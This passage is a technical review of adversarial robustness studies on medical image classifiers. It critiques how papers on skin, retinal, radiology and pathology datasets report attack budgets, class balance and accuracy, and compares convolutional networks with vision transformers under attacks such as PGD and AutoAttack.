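"Medical images" is too broad a category for claims about robustness, because the results for skin images differ from those for radiology. Konz and Mazurowski added ISIC, a dataset of skin images, and measured its label sharpness at about 10⁻⁴, lower than that of every radiology dataset and within the range of the everyday-image datasets. Under attack, some of the networks trained on ISIC fell between the radiology and everyday-image groups, and others were close to the everyday-image group.

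Label sharpness can also differ between tasks on the same scans. For brain CT, it was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting any haemorrhage and 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting one type, epidural haemorrhage. All six networks were more accurate at detecting epidural haemorrhage (80% to 85%) than any haemorrhage (73% to 76%). Attacking both sets of networks would test the theory better than comparing MRI with photographs of animals, because only the labels differ.

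### Class balance

A network that always predicts the most common class has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the test images, and no attack can lower it, so readers need to compare published scores with that share.

On Messidor, the most common grade is 0, with 546 of 1,200 images, so the majority-class rate is 45.5%. *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (2017), the ISIC 2017 organisers' paper, lists 393 benign moles, 117 melanomas and 90 seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless warty growths) among the 600 official test images, so always answering "benign mole" would be right 65.5% of the time. Dong and colleagues seem to have tested on these images plus the 150 validation images, since they report an accuracy of 64.9%, which matches 487 correct out of 750 but no whole number out of 600. The majority-class rate for the combined 750 images is 62.8%.

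Here is the constant answer beside some of their published scores:

| Classifier | Messidor, clean (%) | Messidor, AutoAttack (%) | ISIC, clean (%) | ISIC, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest class | 45.5 | 45.5 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-18, undefended | 50.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 46.7 | 28.3 | 52.0 | 20.9 |
| Wide-ResNet, undefended | 63.7 | 0.0 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
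| Wide-ResNet, HAT | 61.2 | 43.9 | 65.2 | 34.7 |

None of the 30 defended networks in the benchmark is as accurate under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 as a classifier that always gives the same answer. On clean images, 17 of the 30 are less accurate than that classifier. The Messidor comparison is slightly uncertain because the 240 test images were selected at random, and the share of grade 0 among them could easily be five percentage points higher or lower. The gap on ISIC is too large for a variation of that size to change the result.

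On the two-class Messidor task, the ResNet-18 trained with MART kept 49.2% accuracy under PGD at eight grey levels, the best of the five defences, and its clean accuracy was 55.0%. If the task was to separate healthy retinas from the rest, always answering "diseased" would score 54.5%, with or without an attack. MART's accuracy falls only slightly as ε grows, from 54.6% at one and two grey levels to 52.5% at four, as it would if the network gave almost every image the same answer. Balanced accuracy would show whether it does, but the benchmark doesn't report it.

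Comparing the networks with always giving the same answer also changes how to interpret HAT's surprising gain on the two-class ISIC task. If the task separates benign moles from the other two classes, the undefended network beats this constant answer by 2 points and HAT beats it by 6. If the task separates melanoma from the rest, always answering "not melanoma" scores 80%, and both networks score far lower.

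A network that scores below the majority-class rate may still help patients if it catches most melanomas, even with many false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure of how many melanomas a network catches. In the ISIC 2017 challenge, one entry classified 82.3% of the test images correctly as melanoma or not and found 12 of the 117 melanomas, while another classified 82.8% correctly and found 86. These accuracies are calculated from the entries' published sensitivities and specificities.

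Weak training may explain part of the problem with the baselines. Seoud and colleagues graded Messidor using 35 hand-designed measurements and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Their system graded 74.1% of the images correctly, 10 percentage points more than the best undefended network in the benchmark. They had slightly more training data because they trained on all but one image each time, but a difference this large suggests that the networks were poorly trained even before any defence was added.

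### The number of classes

With more classes, a white-box attacker has more wrong labels to target. Dong and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 had similar clean accuracy on ISIC with two classes (64.9%) and three (60.0%). Under PGD with a budget of one grey level, its accuracy fell to 38.4% with two classes and 8.9% with three.

Adversarial training narrows the gap but does not close it. After PGD training, accuracy under a PGD attack of eight grey levels was 43.3% on two-class Messidor and 30.0% on the four-class version. Random guessing would score 50% and 25% on average, respectively, and no attack can lower those expected scores. The two-class network therefore did worse than chance under attack, while the four-class network did slightly better. Averaging raw accuracies over tasks with different numbers of classes hides this difference.

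Transfer attacks show the opposite pattern, reducing accuracy more when there are fewer classes. When Dong and colleagues used PGD images made on another network at eight grey levels, accuracy fell to 21.2% on ISIC with two classes and 38.5% with three. On Messidor, it fell to 10.4% with two classes and 18.7% with four. This is probably because a two-class task has only one wrong answer, so two networks are more likely to make the same mistake. Testing a defence on a two-class task may therefore make it look stronger against white-box attacks than it would with more classes, and may make it look weaker against transfer attacks.

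### Resolution

Shrinking images reduces clean accuracy surprisingly little. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (*Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, 2025) trained ten networks on all 12 MedMNIST datasets at four image sizes. A fully trained ResNet-18 averaged 79.7% accuracy across the datasets at 28 × 28 pixels, 83.4% at 64 × 64, 85.7% at 128 × 128 and 86.2% at 224 × 224. Konz and Mazurowski likewise found little loss of accuracy on their radiology datasets between 512 × 512 and 32 × 32.

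Doerrich and colleagues recommend small images for early experiments because they take less computing time and the networks rank in roughly the same order at every size. They based this advice on clean accuracy, so it may not extend to robustness. Going from 28 × 28 to 224 × 224 gives the attacker 64 times as many pixels, so under a fixed ℓ∞ budget the largest possible ℓ2 change grows eightfold. The diagnostic information hardly grows, judging by the clean scores. This is a reason to expect lower robust accuracy on full-size scans, though a network that averages neighbouring pixels could cancel much of the attacker's advantage.

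The stated resolution of a dataset can also be misleading. Abhishek and colleagues found that the original MedMNIST benchmark made its 224 × 224 images by enlarging the 28 × 28 ones, so each pixel became a block of 64 identical pixels. An attacker can change all 64 separately, though together they hold no more information than one pixel. Results on such images are not evidence about real photographs at that resolution. The newer MedMNIST+ collection has images at 64, 128 and 224 pixels without this limitation.

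With an ℓ2 budget, resolution has the opposite effect, because the total change is fixed and more pixels mean a smaller change to each. An ε of 5 on the 0-to-1 scale, spread evenly over a greyscale image, moves each pixel by 5.7 grey levels at 225 × 225 and by 1.2 at 1024 × 1024. Changing the resolution at a constant ε therefore changes the strength of an ℓ2 attack.

### Training-set size

Two papers that report robust accuracy on the same chest X-ray dataset may have trained on very different numbers of images. Dong and colleagues trained on 8,000 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, while the MedMNIST version of that dataset provides 78,468. Konz and Mazurowski's main experiments used at most 1,750 images from CheXpert, whereas Han and colleagues used 191,027, more than a hundred times as many.

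Konz and Mazurowski give a formula for how the loss on clean test images depends on the number of training images N:

loss ≲ constant × K · N^(−1/d)

K is the label sharpness, and d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. Since d is about 16 for both CheXpert and CIFAR-10, the formula's upper limit on the loss falls by only 13% when N grows from 1,000 to 9,250. In the experiment, a ResNet-18's loss fell by 69% on CIFAR-10, from 0.53 to 0.17, and by 43% on CheXpert, from 1.35 to 0.77. These faster falls don't contradict an upper limit, but the formula is clearly too loose for a hospital to use in deciding how many scans to collect.

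Even with 9,250 images, the CheXpert network had a loss of 0.77, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both diagnoses a probability of one half. It was overconfident and unreliable, while the same number of images produced a good classifier on the other dataset. The attack results are averages over training-set sizes, so they can't show whether robustness improves with more images.

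### One defence on three datasets

Robust training with data augmentation (RTDA) is a useful test case because its inventors tried it on three kinds of scan and got three different results. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, by Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, combines adversarial training with AugMix. AugMix is an older method that applies random chains of simple image changes and teaches the network to give consistent answers. The new loss is

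CE(p(x + δ), y) + λ · JSD(p(x), p(g(x)), p(x + δ))

where g(x) is the augmented image, here including a change of contrast, and x + δ is the attacked one. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three predictions from their mean. It is zero when all three agree. A larger λ puts more weight on that agreement.

Suppose a network gives a diseased X-ray a 90% probability of disease, its high-contrast version 80% and its attacked version 40%. The mean is 70%, and the divergence is 0.11. RTDA uses the cross-entropy on the attacked image, which is 0.92. RobustAugMix, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, uses the cross-entropy on the clean image instead, which is 0.11. RTDA therefore penalises the network much more for its error on the attacked image.

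They compared it with plain adversarial training and other methods on three datasets, using PGD with 20 steps:

| | Chest X-ray | Mammogram | Lung ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 6,432 | 9,173 | 3,119 frames from 195 videos |
| Resolution | 225 × 225 | 1024 × 1024 | 255 × 255 |
| Classes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Training ε | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Robustness of RTDA against adversarial training | 3 to 5 points lower at large ε | Higher up to ε = 8 | Never higher |
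| Clean accuracy of RTDA | No loss | No loss | Some loss |

On ultrasound, RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy at the largest ε tested, while RobustAugMix dropped to about 30%. On mammograms, plain adversarial training was at most about 5 points more robust than no defence for most values of ε, and the undefended network stayed above 50% accuracy until ε reached 5. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high-resolution mammograms are harder to attack.

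The size of the perturbation budgets is a simpler explanation. The paper doesn't state clearly which norm it uses, but it is probably ℓ2, because an ε of 2 under ℓ∞ would let an attacker replace the whole image if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a greyscale image, the training budgets then amount to 2.3 grey levels per pixel for the X-rays, 0.3 for ultrasound and 0.04 for the mammograms. Adversarial training on changes of 0.04 grey levels is hardly different from ordinary training, which would explain why it helped so little. The undefended network is also less resilient than it appears, since ε = 5 is only 1.2 grey levels per pixel at the mammograms' resolution and 50% accuracy is no better than chance.

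If so, RTDA's win on mammograms may come more from its augmentation and consistency terms than from the attacked images. The adversarial training it beat used very weak attacks. A fair comparison would train both methods at several attack budgets on each dataset, up to the largest that still leaves useful clean accuracy.

The ultrasound result has a different weakness, because its training and test sets may share videos. The videos average 16 frames each, and the paper describes an 80/20 split without mentioning any separation by video or patient. If the split was by frame, nearly every test frame has a similar frame from the same video in the training set, and both robust and clean accuracy are too high.

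RTDA's results under changed contrast also varied by dataset. The paper measures them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome. On X-rays, RTDA was the only method that combined good Brier scores on clean and high-contrast images with high robustness. On mammograms, only plain contrast augmentation scored better than RTDA at high contrast. On ultrasound, both AugMix and RobustAugMix scored better than RTDA at high contrast.

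### CT, mammograms and MRI

In an earlier comparison, Joel and colleagues kept the network and the attack the same and changed the images. They trained a VGG16, a network with 16 layers, to tell malignant from harmless findings in lung CT and mammograms and to detect tumours in brain MRI, with equal numbers in each class. CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits served as controls. They attacked all five with PGD at a budget of 0.004:

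| Images | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4 | 25.6 |
| Mammogram | 76.4 | 23.9 |
| Brain MRI | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1 | 71.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.1 | 99.0 |

In each medical row, the clean and attacked accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the attack reversed every answer, including the wrong ones. A CT network that starts with 25% wrong answers would then end with 25% right ones. MRI's larger loss, 87 points against about 50 for CT, may therefore reflect its higher clean accuracy rather than greater fragility. The attack would reverse every answer if it pushed the network away from its own prediction, the default in the software the researchers used, instead of away from the true label. Their later study fits the same pattern, since its undefended networks scored between 50.0% and 50.6% on equal numbers of clean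 and attacked images.

Robust accuracy should be measured without attacking images that the networks already misclassify. Measured this way, it would be close to zero for CT, mammograms and MRI. The apparent ranking of the three scan types only reflects how accurate the networks were before the attack.

The CIFAR-10 network kept most of its accuracy at the same nominal budget, but its difference from the MRI network may not be due to medical content. CIFAR-10 images have only 32 × 32 pixels and the digits 28 × 28, so the attacker has far fewer pixels to change, and both controls have ten classes. Comparing MRI with everyday photographs of the same size, also sorted into two balanced classes, would separate the effect of medical content from the effects of image size and number of classes.

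Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by up to 42.9 percentage points on CT, 35.7 on mammograms and 73.2 on MRI. The gain on MRI is larger partly because gains are measured in percentage points and the MRI network had more room to improve. It started at 6% and could reach about 94%, while the CT network started at 26% and could reach only about 75%.

### What carries over to another dataset?

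If an undefended network fails under a strong attack on one dataset, it will almost certainly fail on another of similar resolution when the attack has the same budget in grey levels. Every medical dataset tested with a competent attack supports this. Adversarial training at a budget of a few grey levels will probably also raise robust accuracy on a new set of scans.

The size of the robustness gain, the loss of clean accuracy and the ranking of the defences don't carry over from one dataset to another. RTDA beat adversarial training on one of three datasets, and that win was probably due to the budget. Similar subject matter is a weak guide to whether results will match, because two sets of chest X-rays can differ in resolution, labels, number of images and share of healthy patients. Each of these differences can change the result by more than the gap between two defences.

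A published result is more useful for another dataset if the paper reports the attack's norm, its budget in grey levels, the image size the network received, the label counts of the test set and balanced accuracy, and splits the data by patient. Most of these take no extra work to report. Researchers could also use existing datasets to test more directly whether results transfer, but they rarely do. Messidor comes in three parts, one from each eye department, so a team could train a defended network on two departments and test it on the third. If the ranking of defences changed with the department left out, it would be unsafe to apply that ranking to a fourth hospital.

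## Do some backbones resist attack better than others?

The choice of backbone can affect robust accuracy more than the choice of defence. Given the same adversarial training on Messidor, a Wide-ResNet kept 17 points more accuracy under AutoAttack than a MobileNetV2. Most of the recent debate is about vision transformers. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that vision transformers are inherently robust and recommended them over convolutional networks for commercial pathology software. Several later studies found that undefended transformers fail badly under attack, in some cases worse than convolutional networks.

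Both sides can be right, because "more robust" has several meanings. A backbone can resist attack well when undefended but fall behind others after adversarial training, or lose more clean accuracy from that training. In the most careful medical comparison, an undefended transformer tolerated perturbations a few times larger than an undefended ResNet-50 did. Perturbations of up to eight grey levels would probably defeat both, and adversarial training removed most of the difference between them.

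### Kidney and stomach cancer slides

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues made that comparison. They trained both networks on microscope slides from a public archive and tested them on slides from other hospitals. The kidney task covered three types of cancer, with 897 patients for training and 249 for testing. The stomach task covered two types, with 191 patients for training and 249 for testing. The researchers cut each slide into tiles, labelled each tile with its slide's diagnosis, and averaged the predictions across each patient's tiles.

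On clean slides, the networks were about equally good, with AUCs on stomach cancer of 0.768 for the transformer and 0.782 for ResNet-50. Here are the kidney results under PGD, averaged over five training runs:

| Network | Training | Clean AUC | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Undefended | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | Undefended | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
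| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

At the largest of these budgets, the undefended ResNet-50 did worse than chance, while the transformer still separated the cancers fairly well. On stomach slides, the ResNet's AUC fell to 0.380 at the smallest budget and to zero at the largest. The transformer again performed significantly better.

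In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' study, the transformer tolerated perturbations about three to six times as large as the ResNet did, depending on the measure, which doesn't support their description of transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust". AutoAttack changed the ResNet's answer on 13.6% of kidney tiles at ε = 0.00025 and the transformer's on 13.3% at ε = 0.0015, a sixfold difference in perturbation size. By AUC, the difference is about threefold, since the transformer scored 0.827 at ε = 0.0015 and the ResNet would score the same at roughly ε = 0.0005.

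Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the transformer's advantage. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, changed 24.0% of the ResNet's answers at ε = 0.0015 and only 3.1% of the transformer's. The transformer also had smaller gradients, meaning its loss changed more slowly as the pixels changed. Its internal features for the different cancers lay further apart than the ResNet's and stayed more separate under attack. These measurements don't identify which part of the transformer's design makes it more robust.

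### How large were the perturbations?

The perturbations in the table are tiny even for this field. The article's main text doesn't give the pixel scale, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0015 is 0.38 grey levels. On the other common scales, it is even smaller.

An ordinary 8-bit image file can't store such a change. If an attack moves a pixel from 120 to 120.38, saving the image rounds it back to 120. An attacker who tampers with image files therefore couldn't use any of these perturbations. They would work only if the attacker could alter the decimal numbers inside the diagnostic software, and someone with that access could probably change the diagnosis directly. The results still validly measure how sensitive the two networks are, but they aren't evidence that a transformer would protect a hospital from attack.

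The true perturbations may have been smaller still. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues showed a doctor three tiles attacked at 50 strengths, and the doctor began to notice the noise at an ε of about 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer. On a 0-to-1 scale, those are 48 and 33 grey levels. These thresholds are surprisingly high, since Curl and colleagues describe changes of 32 levels as clearly visible. Software for pretrained networks often divides pixel values by their typical spread. If ε was measured on that scale, 0.19 would be about 11 grey levels and 0.0015 about 0.09.

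The next budget tested after 0.0015 was 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 25 grey levels. Most other studies use budgets between these two, from one to eight grey levels. If the transformer needs six times the ResNet's ε to fail, it would lose most of its accuracy at about 0.009, or two grey levels. This is an extrapolation, but it would be easy to test at one, two and four levels.

### Why did AutoAttack stop at 55%?

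At ε = 0.1, the three undefended networks in the study all did badly. The third was BiT, a version of ResNet-50 with more parameters and more pretraining, which the researchers added to find out whether those advantages explained the transformer's results. These are the shares of the 450 test tiles on which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
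| FGSM | 64.2 | 62.0 | 55.1 |
| PGD | 64.0 | 63.3 | 60.9 |
| Square Attack | 54.9 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| FAB | 52.0 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| AutoAttack | 54.9 | 58.0 | 55.8 |

These figures look wrong, which suggests that the attacks were faulty. A white-box attack with such a large budget should fool an undefended network on nearly every tile, and AutoAttack should do at least as well as PGD, which it includes.

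The way successes were counted is a more likely cause. AutoAttack and Square Attack succeeded on the same number of tiles for each network (247, 261 and 251), and FAB matched them on BiT. Such different methods are unlikely to match by chance, so they probably reached a ceiling. AutoAttack skips images that the network already misclassifies. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues counted a success when the prediction changed, and they seem to have divided by all 450 tiles. The highest possible success rate for an attack that skips misclassified images would then be the network's clean accuracy on the tiles. PGD and FGSM could exceed that rate by changing the prediction for some misclassified tiles from one wrong type of cancer to another.

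A clean accuracy of 55% to 58% is plausible for single tiles. Guessing among the three cancer types would give 33%, and many tiles carry their slide's label but show tissue that reveals little about the type.

If this explanation is right, we can recover the accuracies from the success rates. Clean accuracy is AutoAttack's success rate at ε = 0.1, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.0015 is what remains after subtracting its success rate there:

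| Network | Training | Implied clean accuracy (%) | Implied robust accuracy at ε = 0.0015 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Undefended | 54.9 | 6.2 |
| BiT | Undefended | 58.0 | 1.1 |
| Vision transformer | Undefended | 55.8 | 42.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 62.0 | 55.1 |
| BiT | Adversarial training | 47.6 | 6.0 |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial training | 54.2 | 50.4 |

The undefended transformer's lead is even clearer here than in the published success rates. At ε = 0.1, however, every network in the table would have zero robust accuracy.

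Adversarial training seems to have raised the ResNet's implied clean accuracy on tiles by 7 points, which is odd because its AUC for patients fell slightly. The tiles were a small random sample, and the two figures may come from different training runs. Publishing the clean accuracy on the same 450 tiles would show whether this explains the discrepancy.

### What adversarial training does to the gap

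After adversarial training, neither backbone was better overall. On kidney slides, the ResNet had the higher AUC on clean images and at every attack budget. Its lead of 0.026 at ε = 0.0015 is larger than the transformer's spread of 0.016 between runs. On stomach slides, the ResNet was ahead on clean images (0.754 against 0.737) and at the smallest budget (0.731 against 0.724), but the transformer was ahead at the two larger budgets (0.699 against 0.679, and 0.657 against 0.595).

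Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ranked the defended transformer above the ResNet because they compared attack success rates. At ε = 0.0015, AutoAttack changed 3.8% of the transformer's answers and 6.9% of the ResNet's. But a success rate calculated over all the tiles favours a network that is less accurate before the attack, because there are fewer correct answers for the attack to change. The implied robust accuracy is 55.1% for the ResNet and 50.4% for the transformer, a difference of 21 tiles that could easily be chance.

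On kidney slides, the defence also lowered the transformer's clean AUC more than the ResNet's, by 0.020 compared with 0.006. The drops were similar on stomach slides, at 0.031 for the transformer and 0.028 for the ResNet. Under the faintest attack on kidney slides, the defended transformer had a lower AUC than the undefended one, 0.932 against 0.944. A transformer that is already fairly resistant to very faint perturbations has less to gain from training on them.

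The most surprising result was BiT's implied robust accuracy of 6% after adversarial training, compared with 55% for ResNet-50, which has almost the same layers and was trained in the same way. This difference between two convolutional networks was about ten times the difference between the ResNet and the transformer. Testing with PGD alone would have hidden some of BiT's weakness. Before any defence was applied, at ε = 0.0015, PGD changed 45.6% of BiT's answers and 50.2% of the ResNet's, while AutoAttack changed 56.9% of BiT's and 48.7% of the ResNet's.

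The researchers also tried AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. At its lowest setting, it changed 62% of the undefended transformer's answers and 69% of the ResNet's, and adversarial training with PGD hardly lowered either figure. The success rate on both undefended networks fell at higher settings. A well-tuned attack's success rate shouldn't fall when it is allowed to remove more detail, so AdvDrop probably missed some adversarial examples. Still, the transformer's large lead under the other attacks doesn't seem to hold under AdvDrop.

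### Studies in which transformers fail

Kanca Gülsoy, Ayas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and enhancing the robustness of vision transformers against adversarial attacks*, tested transformers on public medical datasets and found them vulnerable even to minimal perturbations. Adversarial training brought their accuracy to more than 80%. Using a transformer therefore does not inherently protect a hospital, but transformers could still be less fragile than convolutional networks if attacks need larger perturbations to defeat them.

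Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, make the stronger claim that transformers are more fragile. They trained three networks to recognise five skin conditions, including eczema and melanoma, and attacked them with PGD:

| Network | Clean (%) | Under PGD, undefended (%) | Under PGD, after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
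| Vision transformer | 94.4 | 27.6 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2 | 70.0 | 81.6 |
| VGG16 | 84.0 | 54.4 | 82.6 |

The comparison may not have been fair. Sadik and colleagues don't say which attacked images each network received, but one aim of their study was to test whether attacks made against the transformer also fool convolutional networks. If all three networks received images made to fool the transformer, the transformer faced a white-box attack and the other two faced a transfer attack. That would explain why an undefended ResNet-50 kept 70% accuracy, when white-box PGD reduces the accuracy of such networks to almost nothing at ordinary perturbation budgets (ε). The study doesn't state the ε it used.

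The results after adversarial training have a similar problem. Under attack, VGG16 scored within 1.4 points of its original clean accuracy, which would be extraordinary for a white-box attack at a normal budget. The attack may have used a very small ε, or the test images may have been reused from the attack on the undefended transformer. Neither column is a sound basis for ranking the backbones. The paper also doesn't report the retrained networks' clean accuracy, so readers can't tell how much the defence reduced it.

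Curl and colleagues found higher attack success rates against transformers than against convolutional networks on all four of their datasets, but those rates probably include many images that the networks had already misclassified before the attack. On chest X-rays, both white-box and transfer attacks had a 100% success rate against transformers, which would also be the result if the networks had misclassified every image beforehand. The same caution applies to the finding that ResNet-50 was the hardest convolutional network to fool with a transfer attack (about 73% success) and Inception-v3 the easiest (about 82%).

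### Rankings that change with the dataset

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* gives a better idea of how stable a ranking is, because it compares the same four networks on seven MedMNIST datasets. ZACH-ViT is a transformer that does not use the position of each image patch. Minimal-ViT and TransMIL are also transformers, while ABMIL scores the patches separately and uses attention only to weight them. All four have fewer than a million parameters and were trained from scratch on 50 images per class, with five runs each.

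The paper ranks the networks from 1 to 4 on each dataset and averages the ranks. For the attacks, it first averages the scores over budgets of one, two, four and eight grey levels:

| Network | Mean rank, clean | Mean rank, FGSM | Mean rank, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 2.57 | 2.86 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

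ABMIL ranked third on clean images but first under PGD, where it was the best network on four datasets and the worst on two others, blood cells and tissue slides. ZACH-ViT came first on average under FGSM because it was usually second, although it was the best on only one dataset. The three transformers also differed from one another in robustness, even within this one study.

Most of these differences are too small to matter. On retinal OCT scans, ABMIL had the highest macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) under PGD, at 0.040, against 0.011 for ZACH-ViT and 0.008 for the other two networks. All four scored below the 0.10 that a network would get by always giving the same answer on four equally common classes.

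ABMIL also kept the largest share of its clean performance under PGD, averaging 30% compared with 18% for ZACH-ViT. But according to the paper, ABMIL started from a lower clean score on most datasets. On blood cells, its clean macro-F1 was only 0.232, compared with 0.634 for TransMIL, yet their scores under PGD were almost equal, at 0.102 and 0.108. A network that scores poorly on clean images has little performance to lose under attack, so the high share ABMIL retained isn't a reason to choose it.

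### Do smaller networks hold up better?

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, varied the size of the network instead of its type. They compared four ResNets, with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and CBR-LargeT, a plain network with five convolutional layers. The tasks were detecting pneumonia in 5,863 chest X-rays, detecting melanoma in about 17,800 skin images, and sorting 84,495 retinal OCT scans into four classes. They trained every network ten times on each dataset, with a different split of the images each time.

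All the networks had similar accuracy on clean images, but the smaller ones lost less accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks. CBR-LargeT did best, with 88.4% accuracy on X-rays, 92.6% on skin images and 78.4% on OCT under PGD. The researchers therefore advise hospitals without expertise in defending networks to choose the smallest network that is accurate enough.

The advice has limited value, because the three figures come from the ε where the best and worst networks differed most. At larger ε, small networks fail too. On skin images, even at the very faint change of one grey level, adversarial training improved accuracy under attack by more than 73 points, so undefended ResNets of every size classified fewer than 27% of the attacked images correctly. Much like the transformer on kidney slides, a smaller network needs a somewhat larger perturbation to fail.

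Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that large networks learn needlessly complicated decision boundaries, which pass closer to the images. They base this on plots made with t-SNE, a method that flattens a network's features into two dimensions. Because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances, images that look close to the boundary in such a plot may actually be far from it. The paper's saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, are more informative. CBR-LargeT's maps concentrated on the diseased area, while ResNet-50's were scattered over irrelevant parts of the image. This fits the idea that a large network learns more nonrobust features, but the maps are only examples.

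Small networks didn't keep their advantage on every dataset after adversarial training. ResNet-8 was the most robust of the defended ResNets on X-rays and skin images, but ResNet-50 was the most robust on OCT. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that on X-rays and OCT, the most robust network was also the one with the highest clean accuracy after adversarial training. OCT had by far the most images, so the largest network may have had enough data there to learn the harder task.

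The training attacks were flawed because they were weaker than the stated ε suggests. Each attack took seven steps of ε/10 on X-rays and five on the other datasets, so an attack that starts at the clean image can change each pixel by at most 70% or 50% of ε. A random start would let some pixels change more, but the attacks would still fall short of full strength. Training on full-strength attacks might change the ranking of the networks, especially as Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks stop learning when trained on strong attacks.

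Clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training are linked in other results too. The Wide-ResNet that resisted attack better than MobileNetV2 on Messidor was also 13 points more accurate on clean images, and the defended BiT had the lowest clean and robust accuracy in its group. Some of this link is inevitable, since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. On stomach slides, though, the defended ResNet was slightly better on clean images and worse under the stronger attacks. Still, a defended network's clean accuracy is at least as good a guide to its robustness as its size or type.

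### Designs that promise robustness

Some medical backbones come with a claim of robustness. MedViT, which mixes convolutional layers with attention, is one. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, attacked its large version and another medical transformer, MIL-VT. Their method doesn't push the image away from its true label. It takes a second image x_t with a different diagnosis and changes the first one, x, to minimise

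½ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_t)‖²

where f gives the features that the backbone passes to the final layer. After each step, the software clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. A healthy retina can then look unchanged to a person but have nearly the same features as a diseased one.

MIL-VT lost most of its accuracy under attack. At ε = 0.02, or about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, its accuracy at grading diabetic retinopathy fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%. On a second set of retinal photographs, labelled only as healthy or diseased, it fell from 87.2% to about 27%. Raising ε to 0.10 made almost no further difference.

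At ε = 0.10, MedViT's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 17.8% on blood cells and from 74.3% to 51.5% on skin lesions. Neither attacked accuracy can be right as described, because Shams and colleagues also report that 85.5% of the attacked blood cell images and 73.5% of the attacked skin images received the label of the image they were meant to imitate. If that label was always wrong for the original image, accuracy could be at most 14.5% on blood cells and 26.5% on skin lesions. Perhaps some target images belonged to the same class as the original, or the two sets of percentages come from different images. MedViT may therefore be more fragile on skin lesions than the published accuracy suggests.

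The attack also changed the images much less than its budget allowed. For blood cells, the PSNR between the original and attacked images averaged 55.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.4 grey levels per pixel. Shams and colleagues did not test a convolutional network, so their results show that these transformers are fragile, but not that they are more fragile than a ResNet.

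Akinci Hazir and Ayas (2025), in *Robustness of SEViT and MedViTV2 models under MI-FGSM attacks*, compared MedViTV2, the successor to MedViT, with SEViT, a transformer that also takes votes from classifiers attached to its early layers. MI-FGSM is an iterated version of FGSM that carries part of each step's direction into the next. Without a defence, the accuracy of both networks collapsed. After adversarial training, accuracy still fell as ε grew, but much less steeply, and SEViT was more accurate, at 81.33%. Even a backbone designed for robustness seems to get most of its protection from adversarial training.

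### Is it the architecture or the way it was trained?

Comparisons between backbones usually change several things at once. Transformers often come with more pretraining images, stronger augmentation and longer training than an old ResNet-50, and any of these could affect robustness. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues included BiT for this reason. BiT had more pretraining and more parameters than ResNet-50 but was more fragile, so those advantages alone don't explain the transformer's results. However, BiT's training still differed from the transformer's in other ways.

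Research on everyday photographs suggests that such details matter. *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers*, a study of networks that follow objects through video, describes two conflicting findings. One was that standard transformers are more robust than standard convolutional networks. The other was that the difference disappears when both are trained the same way, and that ordinary attacks reduce the accuracy of standard models to nearly zero. If the same is true of medical images, part of the undefended transformer's lead on kidney slides may come from how it was pretrained.

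ConvNeXt, which uses no attention, gained the most from adversarial training of the backbones in the flawed skin-lesion benchmark by Neethunath and colleagues. If that result holds up, attention isn't what makes a backbone easy to defend.

A fair test would use the same pretraining images, augmentation and number of training passes for a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a transformer of similar size. It would tune each network separately, since settings that suit a ResNet may handicap a transformer. Researchers could compare several runs of each network at attack budgets of one to eight grey levels to see whether the remaining differences between networks are larger than those between two runs of the same network.

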